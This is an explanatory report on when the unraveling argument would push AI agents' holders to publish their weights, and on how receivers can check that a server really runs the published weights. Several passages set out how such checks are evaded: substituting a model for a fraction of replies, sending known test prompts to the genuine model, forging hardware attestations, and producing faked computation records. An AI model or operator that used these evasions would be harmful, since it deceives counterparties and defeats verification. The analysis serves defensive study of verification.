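# When would the unraveling argument force AI agents to publish their weights?

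## What is the unraveling argument, and what would it say about an AI agent's weights?

The unraveling argument is a result in the economics of information. If one party knows something that another wants to know, and can prove it at no cost, the first party will reveal it even if the law doesn't require it, because the second will assume the worst if the first stays silent. Economists worked this out around 1980 for sellers who know the quality of their goods. AI safety researchers have since applied it to AI agents, which could in principle reveal far more about themselves than a seller can, because much of what determines an agent's behaviour is in its weights, a file that its owner can copy and publish.

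That file holds the agent's weights, the learned numbers that, with the code that runs them, determine how a model responds to an input. An agent here is an AI system that acts for itself or for a principal, the person or company it works for. Few agents can publish their own weights. The weight holder is whoever can decide to publish them, usually the developer. In economists' terms, the sender is the party that may disclose, and the receiver is the party that sees the disclosure or the silence and then acts. With weights, the sender is usually a company, although the receiver wants to know about the agent.

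A receiver could use another agent's weights to test how that agent behaves. Suppose a purchasing agent is about to sign a supply contract with another firm's agent and wants to know whether it keeps its promises when a better offer comes along. Conversation is weak evidence, because an agent that breaks promises can talk exactly like one that keeps them. With a copy of the weights, the purchasing agent (or its principal) could privately run the other agent through as many tempting situations as it liked. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists information asymmetries and commitment problems among seven factors that underlie the risks of many AI systems interacting, and access to the other agent's weights could help with both.

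In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. Now suppose each player submits a computer program that can read the other's code before it moves. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes Moshe Tennenholtz's solution, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither gains by switching to another program. This works only because each program can read the other's code. An AI agent's weights are much harder to read than a two-line program, but the reason for wanting to see them is the same.

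### The argument in its original form

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a monopolist could mislead customers by withholding information about its product's quality. With many competing sellers, the answer seemed clearly to be no, because a good seller grouped with bad ones would show its quality and charge more. Grossman studied the harder case of a single seller whose customers have never dealt with it before and never will again, since that seller has the most to gain from hiding something.

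Grossman's example is a box of apples. Buyers can tell from the box's size that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. The seller may withhold information but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, because if it held any apples, say three, the seller could have said "at least three" and got a better price. If the seller says "at least six", buyers can conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven the seller would have said "at least seven". Buyers always assume the lowest number consistent with the seller's statement, so the seller, expecting this, does best to state the true number.

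The buyer needs no experience of the seller, because the buyer reasons only from what the seller could have said. This matters for AI agents, many of which will be new to whoever deals with them. The argument doesn't require competition either, so it would apply even to a developer without rivals. Grossman also concluded that a law compelling disclosure is hard to justify where disclosure costs nothing, since sellers will disclose anyway, but urged extreme caution in applying this conclusion where disclosure is costly. If the argument held for weights, receivers' inferences would be enough to get them published without a mandate.

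Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a different model, a "persuasion game" between a salesman and a buyer. The salesman has several pieces of data about the product. He may report or conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, and he earns more when the buyer orders more. Milgrom proved that the salesman uses a strategy of full disclosure at every sequential equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, and a sequential one also requires the buyer to respond sensibly to any report, even an unexpected one. At such an equilibrium, the buyer shows what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism" and assumes that the salesman withholds only what would count against the product.

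### Four agents

In a simple example, there are four equally likely kinds of agent, with qualities 0, 1, 2 and 3. An agent's quality, *x*, is the value a receiver would put on dealing with it if the receiver knew what the weights show. The receiver pays each agent's holder what it believes the agent is worth. Publishing the weights is free, and anyone who sees them learns *x*.

If all four holders stay silent, the receiver cannot tell their agents apart and pays the average, 1.5. The holder of the quality-3 agent could get 3 by publishing and the holder of the quality-2 agent could get 2, so both publish. The average quality of the two remaining agents is 0.5. The holder of the quality-1 agent could get 1 by publishing, so it publishes too. Only the holder of the quality-0 agent is still silent, and the receiver pays 0 for that agent.

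| What the receiver pays a silent agent's holder | Agents whose holders publish | Agents whose holders stay silent | What the silent agents are worth on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 and 3 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the receiver pays silent agents more than they turn out to be worth, so it has to revise its estimate. In the last row, the estimate matches the truth and the process stops. The holder of the quality-0 agent then gets nothing either way, so it may as well publish. If the receiver and sender can both follow this reasoning, they will go straight to the last row, and the first silent agent the receiver meets will get 0.

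The argument works even when the quality levels are not equally likely. Suppose that 97 agents in 100 have quality 3, with one each of quality 2, 1 and 0. If every holder stays silent, the average quality of the silent group is 2.94. This is still less than 3, so the best agents' holders publish and the others follow in turn. Observers again conclude that a silent holder's agent has quality 0, even though they know nothing else about it and nearly every agent is excellent. But the first holder to publish gains only 0.06, so even a small publishing cost could keep all the holders silent.

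### Why no other outcome is stable

Both 1981 papers allow more than the choice between publishing and silence. A sender can send any message *M*, where *M* is a set of possible qualities and the true *x* must lie in it. Publishing the weights is the message {*x*}. Silence is the set of all qualities, which rules nothing out. "At least 2" lies in between. The receiver's best reply to *M*, in the example, is to pay the quality it expects given that message:

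p(*M*) = E[*x* | *M*]

The sceptical belief puts all the probability on the lowest quality in *M*. A receiver who holds it pays 2 for "at least 2" and 0 for silence. As a result, a sender of quality *x* receives exactly *x* at every equilibrium.

Milgrom's proof, applied to the example, has two steps. First, any sender can publish and receive *x*, so no sender accepts less than its own *x*. Second, a receiver that knows how senders behave is right on average, so its average payment equals the average quality. The four holders can guarantee themselves 0, 1, 2 and 3, which total 6. The receiver pays an average of 1.5 per holder, which also totals 6. If one holder received more than its agent was worth, another would have to receive less, and that one would publish instead. Each holder therefore receives what its agent is worth, and none can gain by hiding.

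In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) separate two easily confused arguments. The first is that full disclosure can last because, if a sender hides something, the receiver assumes the worst and makes the sender regret it. The second, which they call more powerful, is that nothing else can last because, in the settings that Grossman and Milgrom studied, every group of senders that pools contains at least one that would strictly prefer to be told apart. With four agents, the best one in the group always prefers this, since its quality is above the group's average.

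Zero is the only estimate of a silent holder's agent that is consistent with how holders would respond to it, so the receiver's scepticism does not have to be assumed separately. Bayes' rule alone does not establish this when every holder publishes, because it allows any belief about an event that never happens. But suppose the receiver would pay some amount *s* above 0 for an agent whose holder stays silent. Every holder whose agent is worth less than *s* would then stay silent, and every holder whose agent is worth more would publish. The silent holders' agents would be worth less than *s* on average, so the receiver would overpay.

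Unraveling can also fail if the buyer decides to ignore all reports. The salesman then has no reason to say anything informative, the buyer misses nothing by not listening, and neither gains by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. Milgrom set it aside as unreasonable because a buyer shown precise and relevant evidence would not really ignore it. Requiring the buyer to respond sensibly to every report rules it out. The equivalent for weights would be a receiver that has genuine weights, could learn from them what it wants to know, and still pays 1.5.

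### What the argument assumes

The chain of inferences needs all of the following.

1. Disclosure is verifiable. A sender can send a message only if it is true of that sender. For weights, this means that a receiver can check that the published file is the one the agent runs on.
2. Disclosure is free. Publishing costs the sender nothing apart from its effect on what the receiver believes about quality.
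3. The receiver knows that the sender can disclose. Otherwise silence might just mean that the sender had nothing it could show.
4. Every sender prefers to be thought better, and "better" means the same thing for all of them.
5. The receiver reasons sceptically about silence, and the sender expects it to.

Grossman stated the first two assumptions explicitly. His model covers claims that anyone can check afterwards for free, such as the weight of a diamond. A seller can back such a claim with a money-back guarantee, and the model treats a claim the seller will not guarantee as no claim. He also noted that the theorem fails when disclosure is costly. Milgrom pointed out that the first assumption also requires the buyer to be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". If a salesman can hide the fact that he is concealing something, the buyer cannot draw the inference.

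Later economists have found failures at every point on the list. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) reviews work in which unraveling breaks down because some senders have no message that distinguishes them from all the others, which violates the first assumption. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) describes a hedge fund that shows investors only the most recent part of its trading record. The investors do not know when the record began, so the fund can pass off a shortened one as complete. Ali and colleagues add that unraveling can also fail because of disclosure costs, doubt about whether the sender has any evidence, or naive receivers. Their own paper is about the fourth assumption. In it, a buyer who proves to a monopolist how much it would pay gains nothing, because the monopolist then charges exactly that. When one assumption fails, receivers can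 usually still infer something from silence, but what they can infer changes, and how much it changes depends on the numbers.

A sixth condition, so basic that it is hardly mentioned in the classic models, is that the receiver can understand what it is shown. Everything that follows assumes that a receiver with genuine weights can learn from them what it wants to know. That is a generous assumption about files of many billions of numbers, and the argument weakens without it. If nobody could learn anything from weights, a holder that published would still receive 1.5 in the example, the same as for silence, and would have no reason to publish. If receivers can learn only part of what they want to know, unraveling is only partial. Suppose that studying the weights reveals only whether quality is at least 2. The holders of agents 2 and 3 publish and receive 2.5 each, while silent holders receive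 0.5. The holder of agent 1 cannot improve on that by publishing, because the receiver could not tell its weights from those of agent 0. Unraveling therefore stops there, and the receiver can infer from silence only that quality is 0 or 1.

Grossman and Milgrom both saw versions of this problem. Grossman mentions a doctor whose contribution to the study of ulcers would take four years of medical training to explain to a patient. The information may be valuable, but it isn't worth the effort of learning it. Milgrom worked out a case in which the buyer can absorb only a limited number of the salesman's facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable facts that fit within the limit, and the buyer assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the worst one reported. If a receiver had time to examine only a few of an agent's behaviours and the weight holder chose which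 ones, they would be in much the same position as Milgrom's buyer and salesman.

### Who has applied it to AI

The most direct discussion is in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), a sequence of forum posts on how artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with roughly the full range of human abilities, might come into costly conflict with one another. Private information is one of the classic explanations of war between states. Each side knows its own strength and has reason to exaggerate it, so states sometimes fight when both would have settled had they known the facts. One post in the sequence, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, examines why AGIs would not simply show each other the facts.

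The post applies the unraveling argument to strength instead of quality. Players assume that anyone who has not revealed its strength is weak, so the strongest reveal theirs to make weaker opponents give in without a fight. The next strongest would then be assumed weak if they stayed silent, so they do the same, and so on down. The possibility of disclosure is therefore sometimes enough to bring it about. However, the post says that the conditions for unraveling do not always hold, even where disclosure is feasible. Agents may be unable to disclose, for instance because the computation is intractable, or they may be able to but lack an incentive. As a remedy for the lack of incentive, the post suggests conditional disclosure, made only to parties that have bound themselves to agreed terms.

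DiGiovanni and Clifton took this further in their 2023 paper on computer agents that can inspect one another and make binding commitments. They also start from full unraveling as the standard result and list ways for it to fail, including disclosure costs and doubt about whether a player is able to disclose. In their main example, removing those two obstacles would not be enough for full unraveling, because a country that lets inspectors assess its army also shows them where it is vulnerable. They presented their results as an upper bound on how well advanced agents could cooperate, and wrote that the abilities they assumed were beyond the systems of the time. Both works therefore make a conditional claim, whose force depends on how many of the conditions hold in a given case, and neither predicts that agents will publish their weights.

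*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) uses the same logic to show that the power to disclose can hurt the side that has it. In its game, an AI that wants to help a defender knows whether the defender is strong or weak and can announce this publicly. An attacker then chooses between a major attack, a minor one and none. If the AI stays silent about a strong defender, the attacker infers that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, which cuts the defender's payoff from 3 to 0. The AI therefore announces when the defender is strong, so the attacker can identify a weak defender whether or not the AI speaks. Averaged over both cases, the defender does worse than it would with no AI.

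The four-agent example has no such loss. Holders receive 1.5 on average with or without disclosure, and unraveling only moves money from holders of worse agents to holders of better ones. The loss in the attack game arises because the attacker's response changes the defender's payoff unevenly. A defender in that position would want to commit its AI in advance to revealing nothing, which the paper notes would restore the original outcome. The attacker would then learn nothing from the AI's silence, because a strong defender's AI would also be silent.

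## How can a receiver check that the published weights are the ones running?

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni suggested in their forum posts that AGIs could avoid conflict by letting counterparts inspect copies of them. A reader asked how anyone would tell a true copy from a fake. One of the three replied that the question was important and that people can overlook it when arguing for optimism. Much work existed on open-source game theory, which studies programs that can read one another's code, but the respondent knew of none that explained how an agent could get enough evidence that it held the other's actual code. The three had assumed that AGIs might solve this in ways people can't anticipate. The respondent still found that plausible, but said that AGIs might equally find new ways to deceive one another.

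A commenter also pointed out that full access to the machine an AGI was talking from would not settle the question, because that machine might hold a modified copy while the original ran elsewhere. The commenter's best suggestion was to have a trusted third party sign the model or run the server.

Anyone with enough hardware can check that a published file is a working model by loading it and talking to it. It is much harder to check that the file produced the behaviour the receiver is dealing with, because the receiver sees only messages from a server it doesn't control. The unraveling argument depends on this second check. In the four-agent example, the holder of the quality-0 agent could publish the weights of the quality-3 agent and go on running its own. The published file would pass every test of quality. If receivers had no way to notice the substitution, every holder would publish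 the same excellent file, and nobody would learn anything from it.

Most research on this problem is about companies that rent out access to open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. Such a company can save money by advertising a large model and secretly serving a cheaper one. A weight holder that wants its agent to look more trustworthy than it is has a different motive, and would be willing to pay to run the published model alongside the one its agent actually uses. Some checks that deter the first kind of cheating therefore do little against the second.

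### Comparing answers with a copy

A receiver with the published weights can put the same prompts to its own copy and to the sender's agent, without the sender's cooperation or knowledge. But the receiver can't rely on the answers being identical, because the same weights can produce different ones. Models pick their words partly at random. Even with the randomness switched off, answers can differ because chips round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on the order of addition. One changed word affects everything after it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to commercial providers and to their own copies of two small models, with the randomness off, and never got an exact match.

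Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared collections of answers instead. The auditor puts a set of prompts to the server several times each, does the same with its own copy, and measures how far apart the two collections are:

D = E[k(*a*, *a*′)] + E[k(*b*, *b*′)] − 2E[k(*a*, *b*)]

Here *a* and *a*′ are two answers from the auditor's copy and *b* and *b*′ are two from the server, all to the same prompt. E is an average, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word). If both sets of answers come from the same model, answers resemble each other as much across the sets as within them, and D is close to zero. To test whether D is too large to be chance, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random piles and count how often the piles differ by at least as much.

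Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with about ten answers to each, and set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Its median power, or chance of detecting a real alteration, was 77.4% for watermarking and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. The test detected every complete swap of one model for another, except between close relatives such as the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, which it told apart 75% of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial servers of Llama models, at less than $1 per audit, and 11 did not match the weights Meta had released.

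The experiment on fine-tuning, further training that changes how a model behaves, is more relevant to an agent's character. After one pass through 1,000 new examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the new examples were computer code and the test prompts were fragments of Wikipedia. So if a holder publishes a promise-keeping agent but runs a version retrained to break promises, a receiver might detect the switch with prompts that have nothing to do with promises.

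*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that sends the server no repeated prompts, because a provider could use them to recognise an audit. The auditor sends each of 100 ordinary user prompts once to the server and 100 times to its own copy of the published model. It scores each answer by how far down the copy's list of likely next tokens the chosen tokens were, then ranks the server's answer among the copy's 100. If the server runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any rank, so over many prompts the ranks should spread out evenly. The test was good at catching a server that secretly added instructions to misbehave, with a statistical power of 86% to 90% when averaged over every share of altered answers from none to all. The average power was 39% to 64% for models quantised to 4 bits per weight and at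 most 13% for 8-bit versions, which is close to useless.

A dishonest sender can easily counter these checks by using the other model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues tried this against the test from *Model Equality Testing*, using a large Llama model and its 8-bit version. When a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate, so it did no better than guessing.

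*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this case. The test measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, corrects for harmless settings that shift all the answers together, and counts the answers that are still very surprising instead of averaging over all of them. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request style. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest servers at most 6.9% of the time. Adapted versions of the two older tests never detected a 10% substitution under the same conditions.

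The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. With ordinary user requests, *API-TAIL*'s test never detected it at 10%, even with 400 requests, and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. This is a problem for receivers because a sender with something to hide would probably substitute a model closely related to the published one.

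A receiver can miss rare substitutions however good its statistical test is. If the sender answers a random share ρ of requests from another model, the probability that *n* test requests include at least one such answer is 1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ. With 200 requests, that is 87% for a share of 1% and 18% for a share of 0.1%, and a single odd answer is rarely enough to prove substitution. The sender can also choose which requests to answer with another model. Cai and colleagues describe providers that could recognise well-known test questions and send those to the genuine model. In the supply contract from the opening example, the seller's firm could run the published weights except in the few moments it cares about, when a better offer arrives. A receiver that tests with ordinary conversation would see nothing wrong.

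Some receivers will have the weights but not the hardware to run them. They can compare the sender's agent with a server they trust to run the same weights, and very short answers are enough. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for things like a random number between 1 and 100 or a favourite colour, in four languages. Models don't choose randomly, and each favours different answers. With about 120 such questions, the error rate was 10.6%, both for rejecting genuine models and for accepting impostors. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, built a similar test that needs 250 requests and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. They say that it assesses a server's behaviour and does not verify the weights behind it.

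The same is true of every test in this group. A receiver can only compare answers to the prompts it tries, and those are unlikely to include the ones on which a dishonest sender's published and running models differ. If the two models gave the same answers to every possible prompt, the receiver would have no reason to care which one was running.

### Re-running the conversation with a known seed

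It would be better to check the actual messages the receiver is about to rely on. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this by taking the randomness out of the comparison. A language model gives each possible next token a score. The server adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a number that starts the random-number generator, so the same seed always gives the same noise.

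1. The receiver chooses the seed, and the server uses it to write its reply.
2. The receiver feeds the prompt and the finished reply through its own copy of the weights in one pass, which is much faster than writing the reply from scratch.
3. At each position, the receiver adds the same noise to its own scores and finds the token that its copy would have picked.
4. If the server sent a different token, the receiver records the gap between the two totals. If the tokens match, the gap is zero.
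5. The receiver averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with what honest servers produce.

In symbols, if the copy would have picked token *v* and the server sent token *s*, the gap is

(ℓ[*v*] + *T*·*g*[*v*]) − (ℓ[*s*] + *T*·*g*[*s*])

where ℓ is the score, *g* is the noise and *T* is the temperature, a setting for how random the choice should be. Suppose that the copy scores "accept" at 4.0 and "refuse" at 3.2, and that the noise adds 0.1 and 0.5. The totals are 4.1 and 3.7, so an honest server should say "accept". If it says "refuse", the gap is 0.4. Rounding can produce a gap like that when two totals are nearly equal, but it seldom produces a large one. On an honest server, over 98% of tokens match exactly.

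Karvonen and colleagues tested the method by altering one thing about the server at a time. The table gives their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models, with honest servers running on mixed hardware. Each figure is the chance that a batch of tokens from the altered server scores worse than an honest batch, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | Weights cut to 4 bits | Working memory cut to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
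|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

When the receiver used the same hardware and software as the server, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the small change in temperature. A long negotiation could plausibly produce that many. These alterations concern precision and settings, however, and a retrained agent might be easier or harder to catch, depending on how often it would choose different words. If it departs from the published model in a single sentence, averaging may hide the difference. The same study simulated a fault that affected 1% of tokens, and one version of it on this model could not be detected from the average gap. A test that used only the largest gaps detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

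The study also offers a faster check, in which the server sends a compressed record of the model's internal calculations with each reply. This check detected 4-bit weights from only two tokens. But it shows only that the published model computes these values when given this text. A sender could write the reply with a hidden model, run the published model over the finished text, and send a record that passes the check. Karvonen and colleagues point out this weakness in such methods generally. They think the extra computation deters this in practice, since a cheat who has to run the published model anyway saves no computation. That reasoning fails when the sender's aim is to mislead. Against such a sender, the receiver needs the version with the shared seed, which also constrains the choice of words.

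This check requires the sender to accept the receiver's seed on real traffic. The receiver can avoid needing a seed by asking for replies with the randomness off, but a dishonest sender could then run the published weights for those requests only. The receiver also needs everything the agent had in front of it when it replied. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists the weights, the full text of the context and the seed as what a customer of a closed model never has. Publishing the weights supplies only the first. A negotiating agent's context includes its principal's private instructions, such as the highest price it may pay, and few principals would hand those over during a negotiation. They might show them to a neutral auditor, or to the other side once the deal is done, but by then the receiver has already relied on what the agent said.

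A bad score does not prove dishonesty, either. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five commercial providers of a small Llama model, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Two were close to what they advertised and three diverged. Two of those three were using an older conversation format, which probably explained much of the difference. To avoid such false alarms, a receiver has to agree with the sender beforehand on the exact software and settings.

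### Attestation

Attestation is a statement, signed by hardware, about which software and data a machine has loaded. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how it works. The processor closes off part of its memory so nothing else on the machine, including the operating system, can read or change it. As the machine starts up, the hardware computes a hash of each piece of software it loads. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing any part of the file changes the code. The hardware signs the list of hashes with its own secret key, and anyone can check the signature.

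A hash is also a simple form of commitment, because publishing this short code ties the publisher to a specific file without revealing it. A receiver that has the published weights can compute their hash and look for it in the signed statement. However, the hardware measures what the machine loads at startup, and the server reads the weights from disk later, so that measurement doesn't cover them.

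Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models on such hardware, avoids this problem with a tree of hashes. Its software splits the weights into 4-kilobyte blocks and hashes each one, then repeatedly hashes groups of hashes until a single 32-byte root hash represents the whole file, which might be 140 gigabytes. The root goes into the machine's startup settings, so the signed statement covers it. Whenever the server reads a block of weights, the operating system hashes the block, follows the tree up to the root and returns an error if anything doesn't match. The machine therefore commits to the weights before loading them and cannot load any others from that disk. A receiver builds the same tree from the published file and compares the roots.

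This check adds little overhead. Tinfoil reports that the tree takes up 0.8% more storage and that loading the model takes about 80% longer, but the check adds nothing once the weights are in the graphics chip's memory. Separately, Cai and colleagues found that running inside the protected hardware reduced total output by under 3% when a server handled 64 requests at once and by about 15% when it handled one. The check gives a match or a mismatch rather than a detection rate, and changing a single weight produces a mismatch just as using a different model does.

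*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a variant in which the server itself hashes the weights it has loaded and adds the hash to the signed statement. The receiver can trust the hash because the server's code is public and the hardware attests that the server is running that code.

A sender could still keep one attested server for show and negotiate from another, as the forum commenter feared, so the signature has to cover the replies too. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the hardware hashes the weights once at startup. For each reply, it then signs a statement linking the weights, the input, the standing instructions and the output. Each statement also includes a number the receiver has just supplied, so the sender can't reuse an old one. The input appears only as a commitment, so the sender can keep it private, which re-running the conversation would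 not allow.

Cai and colleagues write that attestation shifts trust from the provider's honesty to the hardware manufacturer's integrity. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that whoever provides the machine must guarantee that its secret key has not leaked and that the machine measures correctly. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed that someone with physical access to a server can forge its attestations. Chip makers treat such attacks as out of scope, so users have to trust whoever hosts the machine.

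Relying on attestation may be acceptable for a customer who rents a model from a large cloud company, which has a reputation to protect and no stake in what the model says. But many weight holders run their own machines. A sender that owns the server has both the physical access to forge an attestation and a reason to do so. Its attestation can still reassure the receiver that no outsider has tampered with the weights, but the receiver has only the sender's word that the sender itself hasn't tampered with the hardware.

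The remedy is to have a neutral company host the agent. Once the holder has published the weights, this reveals no secret, and the protected hardware can keep each side's private instructions from the other. Two firms negotiating a supply contract could probably agree on a host, but two rival states might not find one they both trust. The forum posts were about conflict between parties like these states.

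### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof lets the receiver check which weights produced a reply without having to trust the machine's owner. The server sends the reply with a proof that the published weights, given this prompt and this seed, produce exactly this reply. The receiver can check the proof on an ordinary computer without running the model.

The difficulty has always been the amount of computation a proof requires. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 986 seconds to prepare a commitment to the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model and another 803 seconds to prove a single pass through it, according to Karvonen and colleagues. *Sable* (Solberg, November 2026) needs 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM. On one graphics card, it proves a pass of 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds. That is 41 to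 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and it costs about 6.4 cents. The proof is 134.8 mebibytes, and the receiver can check it in 19 seconds on one processor core.

Sable first converts the model into one that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary models work with rounded decimals, and the rounding varies between machines, so there is no single correct output to prove. The whole-number version has exactly one correct result at every step, including the choice of each token. Anyone can make this version from the published weights with a public program and compute a commitment to it, so the receiver does not have to trust the sender for either.

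The server then runs this version and proves that every intermediate number follows from the ones before it. There can be hundreds of billions of these numbers, far too many to check one by one. The main tool for avoiding this is the sumcheck protocol, a method from the early 1990s. Suppose the server claims that 2ⁿ values, given by some formula in *n* variables, add up to a certain total. In each of *n* rounds, it sends a short polynomial in one variable. The receiver checks that the polynomial agrees with the current total and then replaces that variable with a random number. After *n* rounds, a claim about 2ⁿ values has become a claim about one value, which is easy to check. If the original claim was false, the chance that the final one comes out true is at most

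*n* · *d* / |F|

where *d* is the degree of the polynomials and |F| is the number of random values to choose from. With *n* = 40, which covers about a trillion values, *d* = 3 and |F| of about 2¹²⁴, as in Sable, the chance is less than 1 in 2¹¹⁷. Other parts of the proof are weaker, and Solberg puts the error of the whole at 2⁻¹⁰³ per round, which is still negligible. In practice nobody exchanges messages round by round. Both sides derive the random numbers by hashing what the server has sent so far.

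The random seed for the reply depends partly on a number the receiver supplies, so the server cannot pick a seed that leads to a convenient answer. The server also cannot cut a reply short, because the proof covers the rule for when to stop. It can still refuse to answer until it gets a favorable seed, so Solberg suggests that receivers count the refusals.

Each proof covers one reply, so a sender can gain from mixing two models only if it can leave some replies unproved. If the receiver demands proof for a random tenth of the replies it has received, a sender that uses a different model for one decisive reply will go undetected nine times in ten. Where one broken promise could be expensive, the receiver should ask for proof of every reply. For a negotiation that takes ten requests of 4,096 tokens, this costs 64 cents, which is trivial compared with the value of a supply contract.

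The proof applies only to the whole-number version of the model, which differs somewhat from the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions agree on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. For two newer models, the whole-number version scored less than two percentage points lower on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A receiver who wants to know how an agent behaves under temptation should therefore study the whole-number version, since that is the one the sender has to run.

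Another limit is that Solberg tested models only up to about 32 billion parameters, and the biggest open models are many times larger. The receiver must also see the whole input, including any standing instructions, so private instructions are as much of a problem here as when re-running with a seed. Each proof also reveals a little of the weights, and about 19,000 proofs are enough to reconstruct the whole file. This does no harm if the weights are already published, and holders who have not published theirs can use other systems that keep them hidden.

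In the four-agent example, checks like these make publishing informative again, even though files can be copied. Any holder can publish the quality-3 agent's file, but a holder can pass the check only by running that file, in which case the receiver gets a quality-3 agent. A holder that publishes a file and refuses every check has told the receiver nothing, because the holder of the quality-0 agent could do the same. If a check is easy to carry out and the sender could have offered it, the receiver has as much reason to be suspicious of a refusal to be checked as of a refusal to publish.

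| Method | What the receiver has to trust | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers with a copy | That the sender treats test prompts like real ones | About 100 to 250 requests, usually for less than $1 | Rare or targeted substitution, and substitutes that closely resemble the published model |
| Re-running with a known seed | That it has the agent's full input and the sender's exact settings | One pass through the receiver's copy, over hundreds to thousands of tokens | Short replies, isolated departures from the published model, and private instructions that the sender won't reveal |
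| Attestation | The chip maker and whoever has physical access to the machine | About 80% slower loading, then 3% to 15% less output | Forgery, above all when the sender owns the machine |
| Cryptographic proof | The cryptography and the program that checks the proof | 41 to 50 times the computing, or 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens | Covers only a whole-number version, tested up to about 32 billion parameters, and exposes private instructions |

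## What does silence mean if the check can be fooled or covers only part of the agent?

The available checks on published weights all leave gaps. A statistical audit misses some substitutions, and a server's owner can forge an attestation. Even a flawless proof that the published weights produced a reply doesn't reveal what instructions the agent will get tomorrow. *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (2014) distinguishes probabilistic verification, which catches a liar with some probability, from partial verification, which rules out some false claims but not others. A doctored file that sometimes passes is a problem of the first kind, and genuine weights that reveal too little about the agent running on them are a problem of the second.

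### When a fake sometimes passes

Suppose a genuine file always passes the check, and a doctored file, meaning one that the agent doesn't actually run on, passes with probability *f*. In the four-agent example, let the holders of the three lower agents all publish copies of the best agent's file. A receiver that sees this file pass should pay the average quality of the agents that get through:

(3 + 2*f* + 1*f* + 0*f*) / (1 + 3*f*) = 3(1 + *f*) / (1 + 3*f*)

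For an agent that passes the check, the receiver would pay 2.54 if one fake in ten passes, 1.8 if half do, and 1.5 if all do, which is what it would pay knowing nothing.

That is a worst case, because holders of decent agents have something to lose by faking. If *f* is 0.1 and the receiver pays nothing to a holder it catches, the holder of the quality-2 agent gets 2 for its own file but could expect at most 0.3 from copying the best one. The holder of the quality-0 agent gets 0 whether it stays silent or is caught, so it gains from any chance of passing. If receivers paid 3 for the best file, this holder could expect 3*f* from copying it. Full separation therefore fails for every *f* above zero.

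For any *f* up to one half, only the worst agent's holder fakes, and a passing copy of the best file is worth 3/(1 + *f*). At *f* = 0.1, that is 2.73, and one in eleven passing files is fake. The worst agent's holder expects 0.27, all of which comes from the best agent's holder.

Silence is still bad news at this point. No holder would stay silent for less than 0.27, and if silence earned more than that, the holder of the worst agent would be the first to choose it. But that holder now publishes, so a receiver that worries only about silent holders will miss the worst agent. At *f* = 0.5, the holders of the two worst agents both expect 1 from publishing, so a silent agent could as easily be quality 1 as quality 0. At *f* = 1, every holder gets 1.5 by publishing, so none has more reason than another to stay silent, and silence reveals nothing. Publishing is then cheap talk, the economists'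 term for free claims that nobody can verify. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) treats evidence that is easy to fabricate, with lies rarely caught, as only a small modification of cheap talk.

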